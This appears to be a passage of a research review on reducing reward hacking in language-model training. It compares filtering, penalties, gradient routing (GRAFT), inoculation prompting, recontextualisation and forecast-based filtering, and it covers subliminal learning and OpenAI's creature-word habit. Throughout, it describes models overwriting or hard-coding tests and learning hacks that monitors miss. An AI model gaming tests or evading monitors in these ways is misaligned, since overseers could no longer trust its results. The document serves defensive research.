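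One objection is that the labels weren't perfect. A language model did most of the labelling, and a manual check found two or three hacks it had missed. That is up to 2% of the 146 examples, a larger share than the leak in Countdown-Code, so the objection would be serious if those hacks had stayed in. The researchers replied that they had removed them, that the dataset was small enough to read much of it by hand, and that they had searched for telltale words such as "incorrect". They had also seen the effect earlier in a multiple-choice version, where the model reasons and then picks one of two programs. The honest choice in that version is known in advance, so no judge is needed. This answers the objection well, though both versions use the same kind of coding problem.

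The researchers did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have shown directly whether the reasoning is responsible. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

A penalty would have been no better than a filter in this experiment, because a monitor that judges the final program has nothing to flag. A monitor that reads the reasoning could flag some of these examples, but flagging every mention of the tests would discard half the data, most of it harmless. Of ten examples the researchers drew at random, seven looked innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

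### Perfect labels in reinforcement learning

The 2025 coding runs include a similar case. In some of them, the monitor had the true labels, so it flagged every reward hack and nothing else. Hacking stayed close to zero with a penalty, at about the untrained model's rate, but rose slowly to 0.9% with a filter. That is far below the 79% seen in unmonitored training, and it comes from only three runs. But in the earlier two-choice model, a filter with perfect recall leaves no push towards hacking, so any rise must come from something the two-choice model leaves out.

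The researchers attribute what remains to correlated behaviour. An answer that replaced the tests but also solved the problem didn't count as a hack, so the filter kept it. These answers became more common in the filtered runs, even though the filter removed every completed hack.

A selection effect may explain why answers that replace the tests spread. Suppose these answers always pass their own tests and solve the problem 35% of the time, as honest answers do. The filter drops those that don't solve the problem, because they are hacks. The rest are correct and earn the full reward of 3. Honest answers all survive, including the failures, so they earn 1.05 on average. Among the answers used for training, those that replace the tests therefore have a higher average reward, so training reinforces replacing the tests.

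A penalty of 3 doesn't have this effect. The failed answers stay in the batch with a reward of 0, so answers that replace the tests earn 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 on average, the same as honest ones. In this simplified case, a penalty doesn't favour replacing the tests over answering honestly, whereas a filter does, even though both use the same perfect labels.

A developer could avoid this by flagging every answer that replaces the tests, whether or not it solves the problem. That requires knowing which harmless-looking act leads to the harmful one. That act is easy to identify in this task, but it may not be when the hack is a vague habit such as flattery.

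Filtering and penalising with true labels also raised coding performance above that of a model trained without the loophole. The researchers hadn't expected this. They raise the possibility that hacking goes along with poor reasoning in general, so that removing it also helps the model on the real task.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the examples so far, a careful reader could still find something in the data relevant to the unwanted behaviour. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a stranger effect they called subliminal learning, in which the training data appear unrelated to what the model learns.

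*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the main experiment. A "teacher" model is told in its system prompt that it loves cats, for example, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer containing anything except numbers and separators. A "student", which is the same model without the prompt, trains on the remaining lists. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. The filter in the original experiments removed 23% to 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

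Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and with numbers, code and written reasoning as training data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the training data were faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Students became about 19 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the text was unrelated to the preference, and about 18 points more likely when the text contradicted it. Strict filtering for content made no difference, because the content didn't carry the preference.

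Later tests have narrowed the conditions under which this apparently serious problem for filtering occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. The effect was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, weaker when it was very small or very large, and absent when they trained all of the model's own parameters.

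The effect also depended on the system prompt. The next table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B named wolves after training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, at one LoRA size. The untrained model named them 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers naming wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces the model as Qwen | Same | 50.4% |
| Introduces the model as Qwen | None | 12.9% |
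| Introduces the model as Qwen | Introduces it as ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| Introduces the model as ChatGPT | Same | 95.7% |
| Introduces the model as ChatGPT | None | 13.0% |
| Introduces the model as ChatGPT | Introduces it as Qwen | 0.7% |

A preference that mostly disappears when the system prompt changes is a less serious threat than one that persists across prompts. It is also easier to miss, because a developer might test the model with a different prompt from the one it is deployed with.

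In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the teacher's system prompt shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces, and that the student learns a similar shift because this is the easiest way to imitate those numbers. The shift then affects the student's answers about animals too. When they removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it was generating numbers, students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the effect. This would also explain why the teacher and student usually have to be the same model, since another model represents the same preference differently. Like Nief and colleagues, they saw preferences transfer this way only with low-rank training.

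*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle, citing several other tests. But it compared 30 traits and found consistent clusters of related ones, even where the transfer of a single trait varied a lot. Testing a student only for the teacher's own trait may therefore miss some of what transferred.

The restriction to LoRA may matter less than it seems, because LoRA is a common method and the 2025 coding runs used it too. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 depended on LoRA.

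Subliminal learning can't fully explain why training on the honest coding answers increased hacking, because hacking also rose, relative to ordinary training, in models other than the one that wrote the answers. The reasoning in those answers discussed the tests in plain words, so a monitor that read it could have found at least some of the cause, whereas number lists contain no reasoning to read.

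### Filtering by influence instead of content

If an example's content doesn't reveal its effect, a developer could try to measure it directly. Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour, usually by checking whether the update from that example points in the same direction as one that would strengthen the behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on number lists, using three small models and three animals for each.

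The results varied by animal and model. The best method worked well for a dog preference in Qwen2.5-3B. Training on only the 10% of tokens with the highest scores produced as strong a preference as training on the full dataset, while training on only low-scoring lists brought the preference below that of the untrained model. In the same model, the method separated the data much less clearly for elephants. In OLMo-3-7B, scores for whole lists were nearly useless except for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent reason for these differences.

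Masking single tokens, which means keeping the list but not training on those tokens, generally worked better than dropping whole lists. This is probably because the signal is in a few tokens spread over many lists, so averaging the score over a list obscures it. Earlier work had traced the effect to "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. These made up about 10% of the data, and masking them was usually the most effective filter in the comparison. But to find them, a developer needs to compare against other teachers with different preferences.

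All these methods also require the developer to know which behaviour to look for. Attribution starts from examples of the model naming the animal, so it can't reveal a trait nobody has thought to test for. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* instead suggests recording which model generated each example and testing that model for unwanted traits. This would also have caught the honest coding answers, because they all came from a model whose prompt encouraged hacking.

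### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from commercial training in which an unwanted habit spread through both rewards and data. Goblins, gremlins and similar creatures appeared more and more often in the metaphors of OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1. After that model launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with those words.

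Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit transferred and that reused data made this worse. Reinforcement learning made goblins more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model then used the words even more readily. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins.

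OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. It doesn't mention adding a penalty for those words. Removing the signal was more direct, because a penalty would only have offset a reward that OpenAI was itself giving. Developers usually can't remove the signal in cases of reward hacking, because the reward for a hack is the same as the reward for solving the task.

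Even with a word filter, which seems about as simple as a monitor can get, the developer had to decide which words counted. The search also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Filtering only for goblins would have left the other creatures in, and removing every example that mentioned an animal would have discarded many good ones.

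OpenAI gives no figures that isolate the effect of the filter. Mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but OpenAI attributes this to retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress these mentions.

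## Other ways to use the same flags

In gradient routing, a monitor's flag determines which of the model's parameters an episode updates, rather than whether the episode is used in training or how much reward it earns. Ward and colleagues designed one version, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), for monitors that miss some kinds of unwanted behaviour. Other methods change the prompt during training, train the model to correct itself after a flag, or replace the monitor with a forecast of how an episode would change the model.

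### How gradient routing works

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of parameters, called adapters, to every layer. The retain adapter is meant to learn the behaviour the developer wants, and the forget adapter is meant to learn the behaviour the developer will remove. Together they add about 0.7% to the size of Qwen3-8B. Both output zero at first, so the model initially behaves as it did before.

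Each training step then has four parts:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts with both adapters switched on, and the grader gives rewards as usual.
2. The monitor flags some of the answers.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, with double weight.
4. The model answers a second, smaller batch with only the retain adapter switched on, and these answers update only that adapter.

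After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The other three parts always run both adapters together, so they never train the model in the form the developer will use. Ward and colleagues include the fourth part, which they call anchoring, for this reason. The anchoring tasks should ideally have no loophole. For Countdown-Code, Ward and colleagues used 64 answers to ordinary LeetCode problems alongside every 1,024 answers to the number puzzle.

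The earlier group of eight answers shows what the double weight does. Suppose the monitor catches two of the three hacks. GRAFT averages rewards over the six unflagged answers, which gives 1.5, so every correct answer and every hack has an advantage of +1.5. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the two adapters receive these pushes:

| | Correct answer | Missed hack | Caught hack | Failure |
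|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain adapter | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Forget adapter | +1.5 | +1.5 | +3 | −1.5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 | +3 | −3 |

Caught and missed hacks get the same total update, so training does not favour hacks that the monitor misses. If caught hacks were not given double weight, they would get half the update of missed ones, and the flag would act as a mild penalty. Ward and colleagues therefore keep the flag out of the reward and also correct for its indirect effect on the size of the update. The correction assumes that both adapters are the same size.

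The retain adapter's row is the same as a filter would produce. The adapter still gets +1.5 for the missed hack, so from this arithmetic alone we would expect the finished model to learn unflagged hacks, as a filtered model does.

### Results in reinforcement learning

In Countdown-Code, penalties had replaced always-passing tests with a hack that the monitor missed. With GRAFT, the model in training used always-passing tests in up to 38% of episodes, and the unflagged kinds of hack never spread. Deleting the forget adapter then reduced hacking of all kinds to an average of 1.6% over eight runs, below the 4.7% at the start.

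The finished model also solved more puzzles than the starting model. Ward and colleagues report a gain of roughly 16 percentage points, though the averages in one of their tables (79.2% and 60.2%) differ by 19 points. By either figure, it did about as well as the best of the other methods.

In one control experiment, every answer updated both adapters. Deleting the forget adapter then left a model that solved as many puzzles but still hacked in about 22% of episodes, so deleting the adapter is not enough without the routing. In another, training on the LeetCode problems alone taught no hacking but improved performance on the puzzle only slightly, so most of the gain came from the batches that contained hacks. Leaving out the anchoring made little difference in this task.

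The forget adapter had partly learned something more general than replacing a test. With it switched on, the model hacked in about 40% of answers on the editable version of LeetCode, mostly by hard-coding expected answers. Deleting it reduced the rate to about 10%, slightly below the starting model's. But in four of five variants with prompt formats less like those in training, the adapter barely raised the hacking rate, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

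In the six small environments, models trained with GRAFT also hacked less than those trained with filtering or penalties, and they did the task better than the starting model. These runs are a less pure test because the flag entered the reward for 128 of the 640 episodes in each step. Ward and colleagues couldn't find good loophole-free tasks for such a small model, so they anchored on the same tasks, with a penalty of 2 on flagged answers. Without the anchoring, task performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third.

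GRAFT's advantage over penalties held at every level of recall that Ward and colleagues tested. In many cases, flagging just one in ten detectable hacks greatly reduced hacking. However, GRAFT often did worse on the intended task.

### The supervised test

GRAFT's result with Qwen3-32B on the command-line tasks is the hardest to explain as a kind of filtering. With only a fifth of the hacks labelled, GRAFT's model hacked on none of the 99 test tasks when a prompt asked it to, while the perfectly filtered model still hacked on about 30% of them. The two models solved equally many tasks correctly. Ward and colleagues read some of the transcripts from GRAFT's model and found no attempts to hack.

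Zero in 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the result comes from one training run. With ordinary prompts, most methods hacked about as rarely as GRAFT, and the control without routing solved more tasks. The experiment shows that GRAFT can cope with low recall in supervised training, but the missed hacks were a random sample, so it doesn't test how GRAFT performs when the monitor has a blind spot.

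Still, the result needs an explanation, because nearly all the unlabelled hacks updated the retain adapter, and the filtered model did learn from those same hacks.

### Three possible explanations

Ward and colleagues suggest three mechanisms.

Less exploration may be part of the explanation. As in Countdown-Code, a model that already earns full reward with the flagged hack gains little from discovering another, so the retain adapter has few unflagged hacks to learn from. This can't explain the supervised result, where the data are fixed, or the results in those small environments where the model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training.

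Training computes each update with both adapters on, so if the forget adapter already makes hacking likely, a hack that the monitor missed produces a smaller update. In a simple choice between hacking and not hacking, training on one hack shifts the log-odds in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to the hack. If the forget adapter has raised $p$ from 5% to 95%, the shift is 19 times smaller.

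A missed hack updates both adapters, but the forget adapter already contains features related to hacking, so the update may mostly strengthen those features instead of building new ones in the retain adapter. This effect is called absorption.

The evidence on the last two explanations is thin. Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with a method that trains a forget adapter on the labelled hacks, freezes it, and then trains the retain adapter on everything else. If smaller updates were the whole explanation, this method should have worked about as well as GRAFT, but GRAFT did better. To check for absorption, they looked at the size of the gradients in each adapter in some small environments and did not find the clear separation that earlier work had reported.

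The type of adapter also seems to matter. Ward and colleagues got weaker separation with LoRA. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix add together, so training on an unflagged answer tends to change both in the same way, and they end up learning similar things. GRAFT's adapters, by contrast, each have their own hidden units.

### Where gradient routing fails

GRAFT doesn't change the reward, so it can't help a model that no longer attempts the task. Ward and colleagues showed this with a version of the list-sorting environment in which the model didn't learn to distinguish prompts with the loophole from prompts without it, and tried to copy the list unsorted every time. No sorted lists appeared in the batches, so training had none to reinforce. Penalties did slightly better because they made sorting worth learning on more of the prompts.

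Correct answers update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter also removes some of what the model learned about the task. This may be why GRAFT often did worse than penalties on task performance.

A more worrying failure is that the forget adapter may not generalise from flagged hacks to unflagged ones. In the addition task, the monitor normally flags any answer containing "indeed", which covers 81% of the initial hacks. When Ward and colleagues made the monitor flag only the hacks it had previously missed, the finished model hacked about 60% of the time. The same change did little harm in two other environments, which they attribute to the monitor still being able to flag a substantial share of hacks there.

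The share of detectable hacks doesn't predict the outcome by itself. After the swap, the addition monitor could detect 19% of the initial hacks. The monitor in the household-object task used the same four words and could detect only 20%, yet GRAFT worked there. A developer who can't see the unflagged hacks would therefore have no warning of a failure. The developer could partly test for one by deliberately leaving a known kind of hack out of the monitor and checking whether deleting the forget adapter also removes that hack.

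Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, independently tested GRAFT on three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. They used supervised data in which the harmful answers also contained something worth learning. In one task, for example, the training answers combined reckless advice about extreme sports with useful historical background. GRAFT removed the recklessness more thoroughly than any other method they tested on this task. But on Gemma, only 13% of answers included historical background after GRAFT, compared with 94.5% after ordinary training. GRAFT also failed in 3 of 17 combinations of task and model. In one, every run diverged. In another, the forget adapter didn't contain the unwanted behaviour, and in the third, the model wrote nonsense after the adapter was removed.

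Africa and Holmes flagged every harmful example, so they did not test the imperfect monitors that GRAFT is designed for. With perfect labels, a developer could also just filter out the flagged examples, but they did not run filtering on the sports task. Neither study tested routing with a language-model judge in reinforcement learning.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the prompt instead of the update. The training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour, and the developer removes the request before using the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on coding solutions that all hard-coded the visible test case. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test case, the model learned less hard-coding. With two of the four prompts, it solved more problems correctly than before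 training. They suggest that it still learned Python syntax and how to follow the format from the hard-coded solutions.

The likely mechanism is the same as with the forget adapter. If the request already makes a hack likely, an example of the hack teaches the model little. If so, requests that elicit more of the behaviour before training should protect better, and Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four cases. In a fifth, none of the requests elicited any hacking before training, so this measure could not be used to choose among them.

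Small differences in wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

A developer needs the monitor only before training, to find which requests produce the behaviour. Training itself uses no flags, so it treats missed and caught hacks the same. The request still has to cover the hacks that the model discovers during training, and a broad request to pass the tests by any means might cover kinds that the developer hasn't thought of.

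In reinforcement learning the results are mixed:

- In Countdown-Code, Ward and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. They tuned GRAFT's learning rate but not this method's, which may account for some of the gap.
- When they closed the loophole on half of the prompts and told the model so, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures.
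- Khalifa and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated hacking in Countdown-Code once they removed the request. Honest solving dropped early in training, though, and recovered only partly, so penalties and clean fine-tuning data both preserved more of it.
- In the 2025 coding runs, some inoculated models seldom hacked afterwards and others hacked almost every time. The prompt that protected best also cost the most coding performance.

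The second result suggests that, in the others, a model that follows a request to hack gets too little practice at the real task. Closing the loophole on half of the prompts restores that practice. Training on easier problems might help for a similar reason, but none of these experiments combined the two.

Despite this, inoculation prompting has the clearest record of commercial use among the methods here. According to Africa and Holmes's summary of Anthropic's risk reports, it was part of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

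### When a user types the request

Inoculation prompting ties the behaviour to a request in ordinary English, so anyone who types something similar may get the behaviour back. Africa and Holmes measured this on the extreme-sports task by giving the trained models the training request or a close variant, then asking eight unrelated open questions. Each cell below gives the figures for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, in that order. The danger score, from 0 to 1, is for sports questions asked without the request.

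| Method | Danger score | Answers with historical background | Misaligned answers after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.43 | 90% / 94.5% / 49.5% | 54% / 39% / 2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 0.29 / 0.19 / 0.42 | 19% / 14% / 26% | 44% / 29% / 14% |
| The same, with clean examples mixed in | 0.14 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 96% / 77% / 48.5% | 32% / 19.5% / 12% |
| Untypeable request | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.22 | 98.5% / 89% / 49% | 0.1% / 6% / 1% |
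| GRAFT | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.11 | 89% / 13% / 76% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

Plain inoculation lowered the danger score a lot for Qwen and Gemma, but typing the request still brought back much of the misalignment. It made OLMo more responsive to the request than ordinary training did. GRAFT's zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem, because its training never used the request. The stronger evidence is that neither handwritten prompts nor prompts from an automated search brought the behaviour back on the sports and finance tasks.

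Africa and Holmes's own method is the untypeable request. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary, teach the model its meaning, use it as the whole request during training, and delete it afterwards. The behaviour is still in the model and returns if somebody restores the token. The method also worked for reward hacking in supervised training, but failed for sycophancy and harassment.

Part of the problem may come from training on answers that another model wrote. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) compares this with training GPT-4.1 on its own answers to the request. Using its own answers lowered the rate of misaligned answers to the exact request from 21.6% to 11.6%, and the model gave no misaligned answers to a harmless variant or a request for the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, as reinforcement learning does, reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

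### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

Recontextualisation uses one prompt to generate answers and another to train on them. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, so it produces fewer hacks and more honest attempts. The developer then swaps in a prompt that permits misbehaviour and computes the update as if the model had answered that one. If the model hacked anyway, it learns to hack when the prompt permits it.

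Recontextualisation should avoid the lack of practice that seems to hurt inoculation prompting, which, as Ward and colleagues describe it, uses the request for both sampling and updating. Wichers and colleagues had proposed a similar split for reinforcement learning, with the request added only for the update. But Ward and colleagues didn't include recontextualisation in their experiments, so its results can't be compared with GRAFT's.

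The direction of the swap matters, because hacking increased when the experiment with honest answers from GPT-4o-mini did the reverse and dropped a prompt that encouraged hacking. Recontextualisation relies on the same carry-over from the sampling prompt, but uses a sampling prompt that discourages hacking. It also makes training somewhat off-policy, because the model may assign low probability to its own answers under the new prompt.

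### Training a correction

Under another proposal, when the monitor flags an action, the developer adds a message asking the model to try again without misbehaving. The developer then trains only the second attempt against the monitor and leaves the first out of the update.

If this works as intended, the monitor keeps flagging about 5% of first attempts, so the developer can still measure how often the model misbehaves. A fall in that figure would suggest that the training had also changed the first attempts. The developer could then put the correction in a separate LoRA adapter and switch it on only after a flag.

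The proposal did not include an experiment, and its design has limits. It doesn't correct misbehaviour that the monitor misses. If recall is 50% and the monitor catches misbehaviour in 5% of actions, misbehaviour in another 5% goes uncorrected. Training on the second attempt also trains against the monitor, so the model could learn to replace hacks the monitor catches with hacks it misses. The monitor also has to keep running on every action after training.

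### Judging an episode by its effect

All these methods depend on a person or classifier recognising the unwanted behaviour. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) try to avoid this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their method, MCVL, filters experience by predicting how learning from it would change the agent. They tested it on small simulated agents, not language models.

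The agent first trains on data without hacks, from which it learns to predict rewards and long-term value. It then continues in the full environment. When a step brings a reward that differs clearly from the prediction, MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new step in its data and one without. It then estimates how well each copy would do, using the original agent's predictions of reward and value. With $\tilde\pi_+$ for the copy that learned from the step and $\tilde\pi_0$ for the other, the agent keeps the step only if

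$$\hat J(\tilde\pi_+) \ge \hat J(\tilde\pi_0)$$

In one environment, the agent earns reward for moving a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives it +5 whenever it enters. An agent that learns from the +5 keeps going back to the cell and pushes the box down. The old predictions give that behaviour a low score, so MCVL drops the step from training. In a version where collecting the +5 doesn't interfere with the box, MCVL keeps the step.

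Across four grid worlds and three simulated-robot tasks, with ten runs each, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary training led to hacking. This was partly due to the clean starting data. A version that froze its reward predictions after that stage and skipped the forecasts did just as well in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where the predictions were wrong.

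Opryshko and colleagues also found that dropping the rejected steps worked better than penalising them. The penalised steps stayed in the agent's data and trained both copies to avoid the hack. The copy that was supposed to show where the new step would lead therefore stopped hacking, and the forecast no longer revealed the problem. Penalties were already known to be able to damage the detectors they depend on, but here the damage happened in a different way.

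MCVL can reject a hack only if the agent's existing predictions score it badly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. MCVL would allow this if the agent had already learned to value bonuses. Without any clean starting data, agents trained with MCVL hacked as much as agents trained the ordinary way.

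It is also slow. Checking only the surprising steps still made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, even though those models are tiny. GRPO would need a different design anyway, because it has no learned value function to score the two copies and normally discards each batch after using it.
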